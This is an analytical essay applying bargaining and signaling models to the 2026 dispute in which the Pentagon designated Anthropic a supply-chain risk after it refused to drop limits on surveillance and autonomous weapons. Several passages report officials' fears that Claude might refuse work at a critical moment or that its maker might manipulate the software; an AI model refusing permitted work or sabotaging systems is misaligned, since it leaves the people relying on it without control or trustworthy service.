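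Unclear rules can widen an exclusion without further expense to the government. The federal contract clause that implements the ban forbids excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review points out that it is hard to say whether this covers an accounting program with Claude inside it, or a tool that a contractor's staff use for both military and civilian work. Some contractors may find it simpler to remove Anthropic's products altogether.

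The comparison with antitrust fails in several ways. A firm that excludes a rival hopes to charge higher prices afterwards. The Pentagon is a customer, and driving a developer out of business would leave it with fewer suppliers and probably higher prices, so any gain would have to come from better terms with the remaining suppliers. The officials who choose exclusion are also spending public money and may have left office before the higher bids come in, so a cost that would deter a private firm may not deter them. But the Constitution limits how a government may treat its critics, while a private buyer can usually drop a supplier for any reason.

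Courts and legislators can also make the threat more or less believable. The appeals court's September ruling made it more believable by accepting a broad reading of the 2018 law. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a contractual limit the government dislikes. In July, a defence bill in Congress included wording to stop the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Under such a law, the government in the example could choose only between 30 and 0 after a refusal, and the developer would no longer fear exclusion.

 

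### Thompson, Wiblin and Acemoglu on power

Ben Thompson, who writes about technology and business, thinks the government had a motive that procurement models leave out. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he starts by arguing that international law is ineffective because no one can enforce it against a strong state. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, he argues, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Amodei had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military, so the company must accept a subordinate position or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

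This argument changes the payoffs in the example. If breaking an independent power is worth more than 40 to the government, exclusion beats the restricted deal in a single encounter, even if it doesn't deter later developers. Thompson's argument is about where the technology is heading. Thompson concedes that current models are not yet so powerful, and does not want Anthropic destroyed.

Readers disagreed about whether Thompson approved of what he was predicting. The journalist Nilay Patel, quoted in Gruber (2026), saw the essay as a case for fascism. Gruber reads it as a case against rule by corporations, and adds that Congress was missing from the affair.

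Robert Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, replies that Thompson moves from describing what powerful actors tend to do to concluding what everyone else should accept. Wiblin doubts that the Pentagon acted out of fear of private power. He argues that a government with that fear would have dealt with the whole industry, guarded against leaks of designs to China, proposed legislation and tried to keep AI researchers on its side. Looser contract terms from OpenAI or xAI would not have made those companies less powerful.

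Wiblin's argument about motive is more convincing than Thompson's. Exclusion from procurement does not take away a developer's power, and Anthropic kept building stronger models. By August the government was discussing work with the company on one of them, Mythos, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Thompson's claim may still prove right about a later, more capable generation of AI.

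Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, sees Anthropic's exclusion as a display of force. In a column reprinted by the Taipei Times (2026), he recalls that Robert Mugabe, then Zimbabwe's ruler, won the national lottery in 2000, which showed that no rule bound him. Acemoglu argues that Anthropic's two limits would hardly have constrained the Pentagon, so the intimidation itself was what mattered. Future administrations could now impose huge penalties on any contractor they disagree with.

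A reputation model can explain this. Others learn more when a government punishes a firm over something trivial than over something important, because a government willing to accept losses over a trivial matter would presumably accept them over an important one. But Acemoglu also writes that the Pentagon revealed an intention to conduct mass surveillance and build autonomous weapons, since it would not otherwise have cared about the limits. If so, the limits were not trivial to the Pentagon, which weakens the case that the punishment was purely a show of force.

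### The case that officials saw a real risk

Officials may simply have believed that Claude was dangerous to rely on. Suppose they see a 5% chance each year that the restricted system will refuse to work at a critical moment, causing a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 50, which lowers the value of the restricted deal from 30 to −20. Suppose also that walking away still leaves an expected loss of 15, because contractors' products contain the same model. Walking away is then worth −15 and exclusion −10, so exclusion is the government's best choice even if no other developer is watching.

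The answer depends heavily on the chance of failure, which nobody can check. If it is 3%, the restricted deal is worth 0, walking away is worth −9, and the government should buy. Two honest officials could disagree about this, and a single worrying report could change one official's mind.

According to a Semafor story quoted by Stratechery, an Anthropic official discussed the Maduro raid with a Palantir executive during a routine meeting, and the executive took the conversation as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denies that it objected, but a misunderstanding could still have alarmed people planning the next operation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said in court that the worry was that Anthropic would move from raising concerns to manipulating the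 software.

The appeals court found this fear reasonable. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. The judges also accepted the Pentagon's wish for a "clean break". Checking Claude's uses system by system would have taken time and money, with an uncertain result.

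The argument is stronger in wartime, when a failure does more harm. In April, the same court refused to suspend the designation after weighing limited financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military technology during a conflict. Even Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation unlawful, accepted that a vendor that can restrict uses during an operation creates a single point of failure.

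The timing is harder to reconcile with a sincere fear. The district court found that the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, six days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Hegseth did not describe the models as unsafe or insecure at the meeting on 24 February. The government later conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left distrust of the company as the only basis for the claimed risk. Judge Lin concluded that the government's aim was to make a public example of Anthropic.

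Officials might answer that they learned not to trust the company during the talks, and that nobody writes a formal assessment until a relationship sours. This is plausible if they feared refusals, but less so if they feared sabotage, because the Pentagon kept negotiating after it had made the finding.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Some seemingly decisive facts fit both accounts. The appeals court rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because the Pentagon had tolerated years of the company's public advocacy and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. This is evidence against revenge for criticism but not against deterrence, because a government that wants later developers to sign would punish a refusal to sign. Continued use of Claude for six months is hard to reconcile with a fear of imminent sabotage, but a buyer worried about future updates might reasonably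 keep an installed copy running until a replacement was ready.

The breadth of the measures is more informative. Removing Claude from military systems and from products that contractors supply for them reduces the risk of a refusal in the field. Forbidding a contractor to use Claude for unrelated civilian work, or to sell Anthropic computing power, makes the punishment much harsher without improving military safety. Hegseth's original announcement included both the military restrictions and the wider ones, but his lawyers later gave up the wider ones.

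The government's treatment of other suppliers would also help reveal its motive. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests and can change them in later versions. Officials who sincerely feared this would test every supplier's models and control every update, even for companies that had signed without complaint. If they wanted deterrence instead, they would threaten only developers that ask for limits. Wiblin says that the government accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had found intolerable in Anthropic's. If the terms really match, that supports the deterrence explanation, although the two contracts may differ in who decides what the limits mean.

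The Pentagon's motive can also be tested by asking what would have satisfied it. If it was worried about reliability, it might have accepted a tested copy of the model that the developer could not alter, with independent checks for refusals, and left the two limits in the contract. To make an example of the developer, it would have needed the company to give in publicly. *Trump's Attack on Capitalism* (2026), published by ProMarket at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, makes the related point that a government worried about the limits could have used the Defense Production Act. But compulsion would not reassure an official who already feared sabotage, since forcing an unwilling supplier to cooperate would hardly make it more trustworthy.

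Internal messages from before 24 February would be the best evidence of the government's motive, particularly any in which officials estimated how often Claude might refuse or discussed what other developers would conclude. Later memos are weaker evidence because federal procurement rules allow the government to exclude a firm to protect itself but not to punish the firm, so officials who wanted to deter other developers would have had good reason to write about risk.

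## Whether public denunciation informs, punishes or locks both sides in

A government that wants a concession can threaten a developer privately and spare both sides embarrassment. In 2026, officials instead attacked Anthropic on television and social media, and Anthropic published its refusal. In late February, Fortune (2026) called Emil Michael the Pentagon's "most aggressive public combatant". Hornstein, a reporter at The Information, wrote that Amodei stayed calm in public throughout.

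Economists have three main explanations for why a negotiator goes public. The negotiator may want to inform outsiders, turn the other side's customers against it, or make backing down too damaging to consider. These motives can overlap, but the motive affects who is likely to react and when the talks are likely to become public.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

An official loses almost nothing by calling a company a security risk. Economists call such statements cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such talk when the speaker knows more but wants something slightly different.

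Suppose contractors want their precautions against Claude to match the true risk, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The Pentagon knows the risk but wants precautions 10 points higher than the contractors would choose. (These figures are invented, like those of the running example.) If contractors believed exact numbers, the Pentagon would add 10 to each one, so they don't believe exact numbers. It can still tell them truthfully whether the risk is above or below 30. Contractors who hear "low" choose 15, the middle of the lower range, and those who hear "high" choose 65. When the true risk is exactly 30, the Pentagon wants 40, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying on either side of the line. If $b$ is the number of extra points the Pentagon wants, the line falls at:

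$$50 - 2b$$

Once $b$ reaches 25, the line is at zero and contractors learn nothing from anything the Pentagon announces.

Michael was probably strongly biased in March, because Anthropic had just sued the government. He told CNBC that Claude's built-in policy preferences "pollute" the supply chain and could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. A contractor could test that claim by giving Claude some of the work. Michael also said that the designation was "not meant to be punitive", but an official who did mean to punish Anthropic would have said the same, so his denial is weak evidence about his intent.

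Listeners can learn more from an action that would hurt a liar more than an honest person. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) uses education as an example. Even if a degree teaches nothing useful, employers can take it as evidence of ability as long as less able students find it much harder to earn.

Anthropic's refusal can work as this kind of signal. Suppose the price is again fixed at 70 and a refusal always leads to exclusion. A principled developer that drops the restriction loses 50 and ends up with −20. An opportunistic developer loses only 10 and ends up with 20. Refusing leaves either with −50, so it costs the principled developer 30 and the opportunist 70. If customers bring extra business worth 40 to a developer they believe is sincere, only the principled one refuses. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types of player reveal themselves by acting differently.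 If the reward were large enough for both to refuse, customers couldn't tell them apart, which economists call a pooling equilibrium.

The refusal looked expensive at the time. On 28 February, Fortune (2026) warned that Amazon, Google and Nvidia might have to sell their stakes in Anthropic, and that the fight cast doubt on its plans to list on the stock market. Those fears proved exaggerated, but what a signal conveys depends on what the sender expected to lose when it acted. An opportunistic developer that foresaw the later growth in Anthropic's sales might also have refused.

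### Punishment through lost customers

In the explanation closest to the Chicago School, publicity works by making customers leave. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler considered goods whose quality buyers can't check before buying. A trusted firm can charge more than its costs, so it has future profits to lose by cheating, much like the partners in Telser's self-enforcing agreements.

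The size of the punishment depends on how many customers find out. Suppose a developer earns $5 a year from each of ten customers, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Each customer's future business is worth $45. If the developer cheats one customer and only that customer leaves, it loses $45. If all ten find out and leave, the developer loses $450. Cheating for a one-time gain of $100 is profitable in the first case but not in the second, so a victim's public complaint can deter cheating that a private complaint wouldn't.

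Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott measured such losses in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (*Journal of Law and Economics*, 1993) by tracking how a firm's share price moved when the press first reported an allegation of fraud. Fines and legal costs explained less than a tenth of the average fall, and Karpoff and Lott attributed most of the rest to lost reputation. But in 2005, they and Eric Wehrly found that the fall after environmental violations was about as large as the legal penalties. Pollution mostly harms people who don't buy from the polluter, so the polluter's customers have little reason to leave.

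The Pentagon's accusations would probably do limited damage outside defence. Officials said that Anthropic refused to change its terms, which gives a bank or a software company that is happy with those terms little reason to leave. A firm might even prefer a supplier that sticks to what it signed. The accusation of possible sabotage was more serious for ordinary customers, but the government offered little evidence for it.

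Anthropic's sales fit that pattern. By late 2026, more than 11,900 customers were each paying it over $100,000 a year, up from 950, and none accounted for more than 10% of revenue, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*. Its run-rate revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Ghaffary and Forgash's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (2026).

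Growth on this scale does not show that the denunciation was harmless, since Anthropic might have grown faster without it. As Bloomberg reported, the appeals judges wrote in April that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" to its reputation and revenue. Anthropic now says it has already missed out on billions of dollars in business, though Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that no court determined that figure.

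Michael played down the harm to Anthropic in the March interview, calling its commercial business "huge" and the government's share of it a "tiny fraction", according to BroBible's *Defense Department Official Lays Waste To Claude AI As Supply Chain Risk*. That would be an odd way to frighten customers away, but Michael had a legal reason to minimise the harm, whatever the original aim, because Anthropic was asking a court for relief on the ground that the harm was irreparable.

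### How each side can make retreat too costly

Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain by making it hard for itself to back down. A union leader, for example, might stir up the members over a wage demand, so that the employer knows the leader would lose their confidence by accepting less. The tactic works only if the employer learns of the commitment in time to respond.

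James Fearon applied the idea to international crises in 1994, using the term "audience cost" for the loss a leader suffers by backing down from a public position. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), he distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they issue a public ultimatum, since they suffer a loss only if they later retreat, and sink costs when they mobilise troops, which they must pay for whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war.

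To see how the risk arises in the running example, suppose the government would lose 45 in standing unless it carried out its threat, and the developer would lose 35 in reputation if it yielded.

| Choice | Payoff without audience costs | Payoff with audience costs |
|---|---|---|
| Government buys with the restriction after a refusal | 30 | −15 |
| Government walks away after a refusal | 0 | −45 |
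| Government excludes the developer after a refusal | −10 | −10 |
| Developer yields | −20 | −55 |
| Developer refuses and the government excludes it | −50 | −50 |

Any audience cost above 40 lowers the government's payoff from buying with the restriction to less than −10, which makes exclusion its best reply. If the loss of reputation from yielding lowers the developer's payoff by more than 30, the developer refuses even when exclusion is certain. When both conditions hold, the government gets −10 and the developer gets −50, although the restricted deal would have given each 30 without the audience cost.

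If only the government has committed itself to its position, the developer yields and the government gets 60. If only the developer has, the government buys with the restriction in place and each gets 30. If both have, they reach an impasse, even if neither has been foolish.

A public commitment not to yield benefits the developer if it comes before the ultimatum. A government that knows the developer can't yield has no reason to issue the threat, because carrying it out would leave the government with −10 instead of 30. Committing afterwards, when the government can no longer retreat, only removes the developer's own way out.

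In practice neither side knows how firmly the other is committed. Vincent Crawford modeled this uncertainty in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). In his model, bargainers decide whether to attempt a commitment before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Sometimes both then find they would lose too much, so rational bargainers can fail to agree even when each knows what a deal is worth to the other.

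A simplified version uses the same payoffs. Let $r$ be the chance that the developer can't yield. A public threat that the government would have to carry out is a better bet than the restricted deal if:

$$60(1-r) - 10r > 30 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r < \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 43\%$$

At $r = 20\%$, the threat is worth 46 on average, so the government makes it and accepts a one-in-five chance that the talks end in exclusion. But prediction markets in late February gave Anthropic a 14% chance of complying, which implies that $r$ was about 86%. On the invented payoffs, the threat is then worth roughly zero, much less than the 30 from a restricted deal. Officials may have thought compliance was more likely than market prices implied, or they may have wanted something other than compliance.

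The government could have limited the damage by choosing a milder threat. If it had publicly vowed only to stop buying the restricted system, it would have lost face by buying but not by walking away. After a refusal it would have walked away, leaving each side with 0, which is worse than the restricted deal but better for both than exclusion.

### Were the audience costs real?

Political scientists disagree about how much audiences punish inconsistency. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans thought worse of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out of the crisis. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) studied historical crises and found that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to commit themselves to acting, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. Few voters follow procurement closely,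 which also suggests that the Pentagon would face low audience costs.

But these threats were unusually clear. Hegseth set a deadline down to the hour, and Trump wrote that the government "will not do business with them again", as Fortune reported. The formal designation that followed in March appeared to end any chance of further negotiation, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

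Officials' later actions suggest that they had more room to compromise than their posts implied. Michael was still trading contract drafts with Amodei on 4 March, five days after Trump's post, so he presumably thought the administration could present a compromise as a success. In May he told CNBC that Anthropic's new cybersecurity model, Mythos, was "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker. Schelling noticed that people escape commitments by reinterpreting them, and this looks like an example. If Mythos is a separate matter, officials can discuss it with Anthropic without admitting they have gone back on anything.

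Anthropic's position was harder to reinterpret because it consisted of two specific limits. Amodei defended the refusal in an interview hours after Hegseth's announcement, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. If the company had then dropped either limit, its employees and users would have noticed at once.

Outside shareholders can't easily push the company into a settlement either. The Business Times reports that a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the stockholder vote, and that a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. This arrangement makes a future refusal more believable, because shareholders who would rather take the government's money can't replace the people refusing it. It also removes a check on managers who hold out for too long.

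### How different audiences took the same dispute

A denunciation can help its target with one group and hurt it with another because the two groups want different things from the company. The Pentagon said publicly that Anthropic would not drop its limits even for the US military. A user who worries about surveillance has good reason to believe this, since the Pentagon was not trying to flatter the company. For a weapons maker, the same fact means that Claude might refuse a task or cause the firm to lose a contract.

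In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that speaking to two audiences at once can make a speaker more honest, because a lie that helps with one audience may hurt with the other. In private, Anthropic could have told the Pentagon that its limits were flexible while telling its users that the limits were firm. A published statement gave both the same message, so users could learn more from the public refusal than from a private assurance.

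Users seem to have liked what they learned. AInauten's *Scoop* relays a news report that Amodei's stance brought Claude "a flood of new users", which fits its rise to the top of the App Store. Publicity alone could have produced some of this, since many people presumably heard of Claude for the first time that week. Others were leaving ChatGPT over OpenAI's own deal. A download is also free, so it is much weaker evidence of lasting support than a company's decision to pay for Claude for several years.

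A leaked memo caused trouble for Amodei because it reached an audience he hadn't written it for. The Information published the memo on 4 March. By Semafor's account, Amodei railed in it against OpenAI and called Trump a petty dictator. Employees who backed the refusal may have welcomed the bluntness, but the administration was furious. Semafor's sources said this anger spurred officials to carry out the threatened designation. But Hegseth had signed the designations on 3 March, the day before the leak, so the memo can't explain the signature. It may have made officials less willing to reverse the decision or settle afterwards.

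Amodei apologised on 5 March but still planned to sue. The apology carried low audience costs, because the people who cared about the two limits didn't much mind whether he took back some insults. It could have made a settlement politically easier for officials, but any such effect wasn't large enough to produce one.

Contractors cared most about what they were still allowed to do, and Anthropic wanted them to keep using Claude as much as possible. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) said that the designation covered Claude only where contractors used it directly in Pentagon contracts. Michael described the rule similarly on a podcast the next day, saying that he didn't want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with Claude but that Boeing was welcome to build commercial jets with it. Because the two sides had opposite interests, their nearly identical accounts made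 the rule easier to believe than either statement alone.

According to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, contractors had to certify that they weren't using Claude on Pentagon projects. A wrong certificate could cost a contractor far more than switching to another model, so a company might drop Claude even if it didn't believe the accusation. Anthropic also alleged that officials had contacted businesses about the company, according to Parameter. Michael replied that the department wasn't telling companies outside its supply chain what to do. If officials did contact businesses, they would have put more pressure on them than a television interview would, and with less publicity.

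### Anthropic's stock-market debut

From 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq, their price reflected how investors weighed all these reactions. The company sold the shares at $83 each, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $380 billion in February. The February fears about the listing therefore proved wrong, although nobody knows what investors would have paid without the dispute.

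On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. The shares fell that day, and some people connected the two events. Freedom Bunker quotes Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, as saying the stock was "in a free fall" and that this was "maybe not the day to be on CNBC".

The price had begun to fall before Michael spoke. On the first day the shares opened at $111.50, reached $115.10 and closed at $97.17. By 7:42 the next morning in New York they were down another 6% in premarket trading, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The article said investors were still assessing whether a valuation of about 40 times the past year's sales could last. By 8:06 the shares were down more than 10%, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026).

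Other technology shares were also falling. *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026) mentions trouble at the chipmaker Nvidia and the midterm election results, but not the Pentagon. Anthropic closed 8.5% lower that day, at the end of a week in which the Nasdaq Composite lost 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Nvidia shares jump in premarket trading as AI stocks rebound*.

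Economists usually separate timing from cause with an event study, the method behind Karpoff and Lott's estimates. They compare a share's actual return $R$ with the return one would expect given the market's return $R_m$ that day:

$$\text{abnormal return} = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market. Researchers estimate both from months of earlier trading, but Anthropic had traded for only one day. They would also need to know the minute Michael spoke and to compare Anthropic's share price with those of similar AI companies over the next few minutes.

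There is also little reason to expect a large effect. The designation was eight months old, the appeals court had upheld it in September, and The Business Times had warned before the debut that buyers would inherit the dispute. Investors learned at most that going public wouldn't soften the Pentagon's position.

Later prices don't support the link either. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reports that the shares dropped below $76 on 24 November for unclear reasons. Six days later they closed at $106.45, their highest close so far, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The designation was in force throughout, so it can't by itself explain both the fall and the rebound.

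### When talks go public

A negotiator who wants to tie its hands should go public while the other side can still give way. It should make a clear demand with a fixed date, so that everyone can tell if it backs down. The events of late February mostly fit this. The emails between Amodei and Michael stayed private for months and came out only through the lawsuit. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reads them as evidence that the fight was over safeguards, not access. The ultimatum came with a date and a list of penalties, and Anthropic published its refusal the day before the deadline. But Trump announced the ban more than an hour early, which wasted the deadline's remaining pressure.

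If the aim is to punish, threatening publicity is more useful than carrying it out, because a negotiator gives up the threat by acting on it. We would then expect the negotiator to talk privately first and attack publicly only after the talks failed. Michael's television appearances in March fit this timing, but he could also have been defending the decision against a lawsuit. His November remarks are weaker evidence of intent, because he was answering an interviewer's question and CNBC had an obvious reason to ask about Anthropic the day after its debut.

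Someone who wants to inform outsiders should speak when those outsiders are about to make a decision and would otherwise get it wrong. This motive best explains an episode in September. The day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cast doubt on the blacklist, Michael reaffirmed it in a post on X, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the exchange as a sign that the administration was not fully aligned. A contractor deciding whether to use Claude needed to know which official's view would govern its next contract, and it had good reason to believe Michael, whose department would be paying.

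## Whether rival developers can hold out for limits on use

Refusing to drop its limits on use may help a developer's reputation, but the government can still take its business to a competitor that agrees to work without them. Whether a use restriction survives therefore depends partly on how many capable developers want one, and on whether each believes the others will stick to it.

### Bidding for the contract

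In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), Harold Demsetz argued that a market with only one supplier can still be competitive. He imagined a state that orders car licence plates every year. A single factory might make all the plates most cheaply, but it can't charge a monopoly price if several firms bid for the order and can't easily collude.

Developers can compete by allowing more uses as well as by charging less. In the running example, whose figures are invented, the first developer loses $50 million a year by dropping its restriction. Suppose a rival has an equally good model but would lose only $20 million a year, perhaps because its staff and customers care less about the restriction.

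| Bid | Value to the government | Cost to the developer | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer, with the restriction | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| First developer, without it | 130 | 90 | 40 |
| Rival, without it | 130 | 60 | 70 |

The joint surplus is the most a developer can offer the government without making a loss. The first developer's best bid is the restricted system at a price of 40, which gives the government 60. The rival can match that by charging 70 for unrestricted use and still earn 10. So the first developer can keep both the contract and the restriction only while its technical lead makes its model worth at least 10 more than the rival's. If the model is worth 15 more, the developer wins at a price of 45 and earns 5.

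If the price is fixed at 70, the first developer can't offer a discount, so its model has to be worth 30 more. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements resembled this case, since four developers each got the same $200 million ceiling. Actual payments were much smaller. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's agreement. A discount on so small a sum would have been unlikely to decide who got the work.

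With either kind of price, the government gets what it wants by switching. The rival's bid gives it 60, and excluding the first developer as well would lower that by 10, so this contract alone gives it no reason to punish the first developer. It might still want to frighten other developers, but it has less need to when one of them already offers unrestricted use. OpenAI's contract amendment for classified networks is dated 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement. Officials therefore probably knew they had a willing replacement when they moved against Anthropic, which makes the designation harder to explain as a way of getting better terms.

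However, the replacement wasn't ready to use. If the government has to spend 35 to integrate the rival's system, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the rival's advantage of 10 a year doesn't recoup that spending until the fifth year.

Demsetz's critics objected that a winning bid sets only the initial terms of a relationship. In 1976 Oliver Williamson described a cable television franchise in Oakland, California, whose winner later persuaded the city to relax the terms. OpenAI's terms also changed soon after the award, but that change added limits.

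Another problem with letting bids decide the terms is that the people the government might use the system to watch don't get to bid. The auction selects the terms worth most to the buyer and the winning seller.

### When holding out needs company

Suppose now that two equally good developers serve the Pentagon at a fixed price of 70. The government splits the work evenly if they offer the same terms, and otherwise gives all of it to the more permissive one. Each developer's costs and losses are proportional to its share of the work. A developer with the whole contract earns 30 if the restriction stays, and 30 minus its loss if the restriction is dropped.

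| Loss from dropping the restriction on the whole contract | Both hold out | This developer alone drops it | Both drop it | This developer alone holds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 15 | −20 | −10 | 0 |

With a loss of 10, a developer does better by dropping the restriction whatever the other does. It earns 20 instead of 15 if the other keeps the restriction, and 10 instead of 0 if the other drops it. Both therefore drop it and earn 10 each, although each would have earned 15 if both had held out. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each confess although both would be better off staying silent.

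A loss of 20 produces an assurance game, in which each player cooperates if it expects the other to. If its rival holds out, a developer earns 15 by holding out too and 10 by giving in. If its rival gives in, it does better to give in as well. Each developer therefore holds out only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. With a loss of 50, a developer holds out whatever it expects its rival to do.

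More competitors make joint restraint harder, because each gets a smaller share by holding out and the whole contract by breaking ranks. With $N$ developers, a loss of $L$ gives an assurance game only if:

$$30 - \frac{30}{N} < L < 30$$

With two developers, $L$ must be between 15 and 30. With four, the number that signed in 2025, $L$ must be between 22.5 and 30, so developers with a loss of 20 again face a prisoners' dilemma.

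A single developer willing to accept use without limits can also undermine the others' confidence that their rivals will hold out, if its model is good enough. According to Tillipman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in March that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

The threat of exclusion makes even a determined developer's choice depend on what its rivals do. Suppose the government excludes a developer that holds out alone, leaving it with a payoff of −50. The developer in the bottom row then prefers to drop the restriction if its rival does, because dropping it gives a payoff of −10. It would still hold out if its rival did too, because a government that excluded both would have nobody to buy from.

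The OpenAI and Google employees who signed a letter backing Anthropic may have been trying to supply the missing assurance that rival developers would also hold out. Although they could not commit their employers to anything, they could discourage them from giving in by signaling that staff would be unhappy if they did.

### Concessions that rivals can't see

Even if all developers would gain from holding out, each needs to know that none of the others has secretly given in. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats collusion as a problem of information. A firm that can secretly break an agreement earns more, and the others find out mainly by noticing that customers have moved. If rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one price cut, they have a 63% chance of hearing about at least one in 100. When a firm makes a single concession to one large buyer, such as a government, the chance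 that rivals hear about it is still only 1%.

Stigler predicted that collusion would work better against governments than against other buyers, because governments usually opened sealed bids in public and so exposed any price cut. The Pentagon, however, negotiates its frontier AI purchases privately, and journalists had to sue for the contracts.

Stigler also noticed that firms hide price cuts in other parts of a deal. A developer can similarly hide looser limits on use by publishing a strict policy and signing a more permissive contract. Buyers can exploit the secrecy too. Stigler wrote that they often invent offers to test a seller's rivals. When Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, Amodei had no obvious way to check whether this was true.

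Developers could get into legal trouble by showing each other their contracts. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a joint refusal to sell without certain limits might count as one. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had refused court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. In 1978 it rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Developers could reply that a use limit is not a price and that they would still compete on everything else, but few would want to be the first to test that argument in court. OpenAI reportedly believed that antitrust law prevented it from comparing terms with Anthropic during the February talks.

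Developers have more freedom if they act separately. According to Kaplow's *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing*, most commentators think the law forbids only coordination that firms reach through certain kinds of communication, such as secret negotiations. Under this view, each developer could publish its limits and watch what the others do, though Kaplow thinks the view rests on misconceptions. Developers can also lobby Congress together for a law binding them all.

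OpenAI instead asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. If the buyer sets common terms, the sellers don't have to agree on them with each other.

### What the rivals signed

Developers had been loosening their limits before the Pentagon demanded it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and that Google dropped its ban on surveillance and weapons technology in 2025. These changes are consistent with competition gradually unravelling the limits, although the companies may also have changed their minds about working with the military.

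OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two are close to Anthropic's limits, but the contract language allows use for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

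After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language to their deal on 2 March. Under the new terms, the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use the system. Altman admitted that the original deal had been "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

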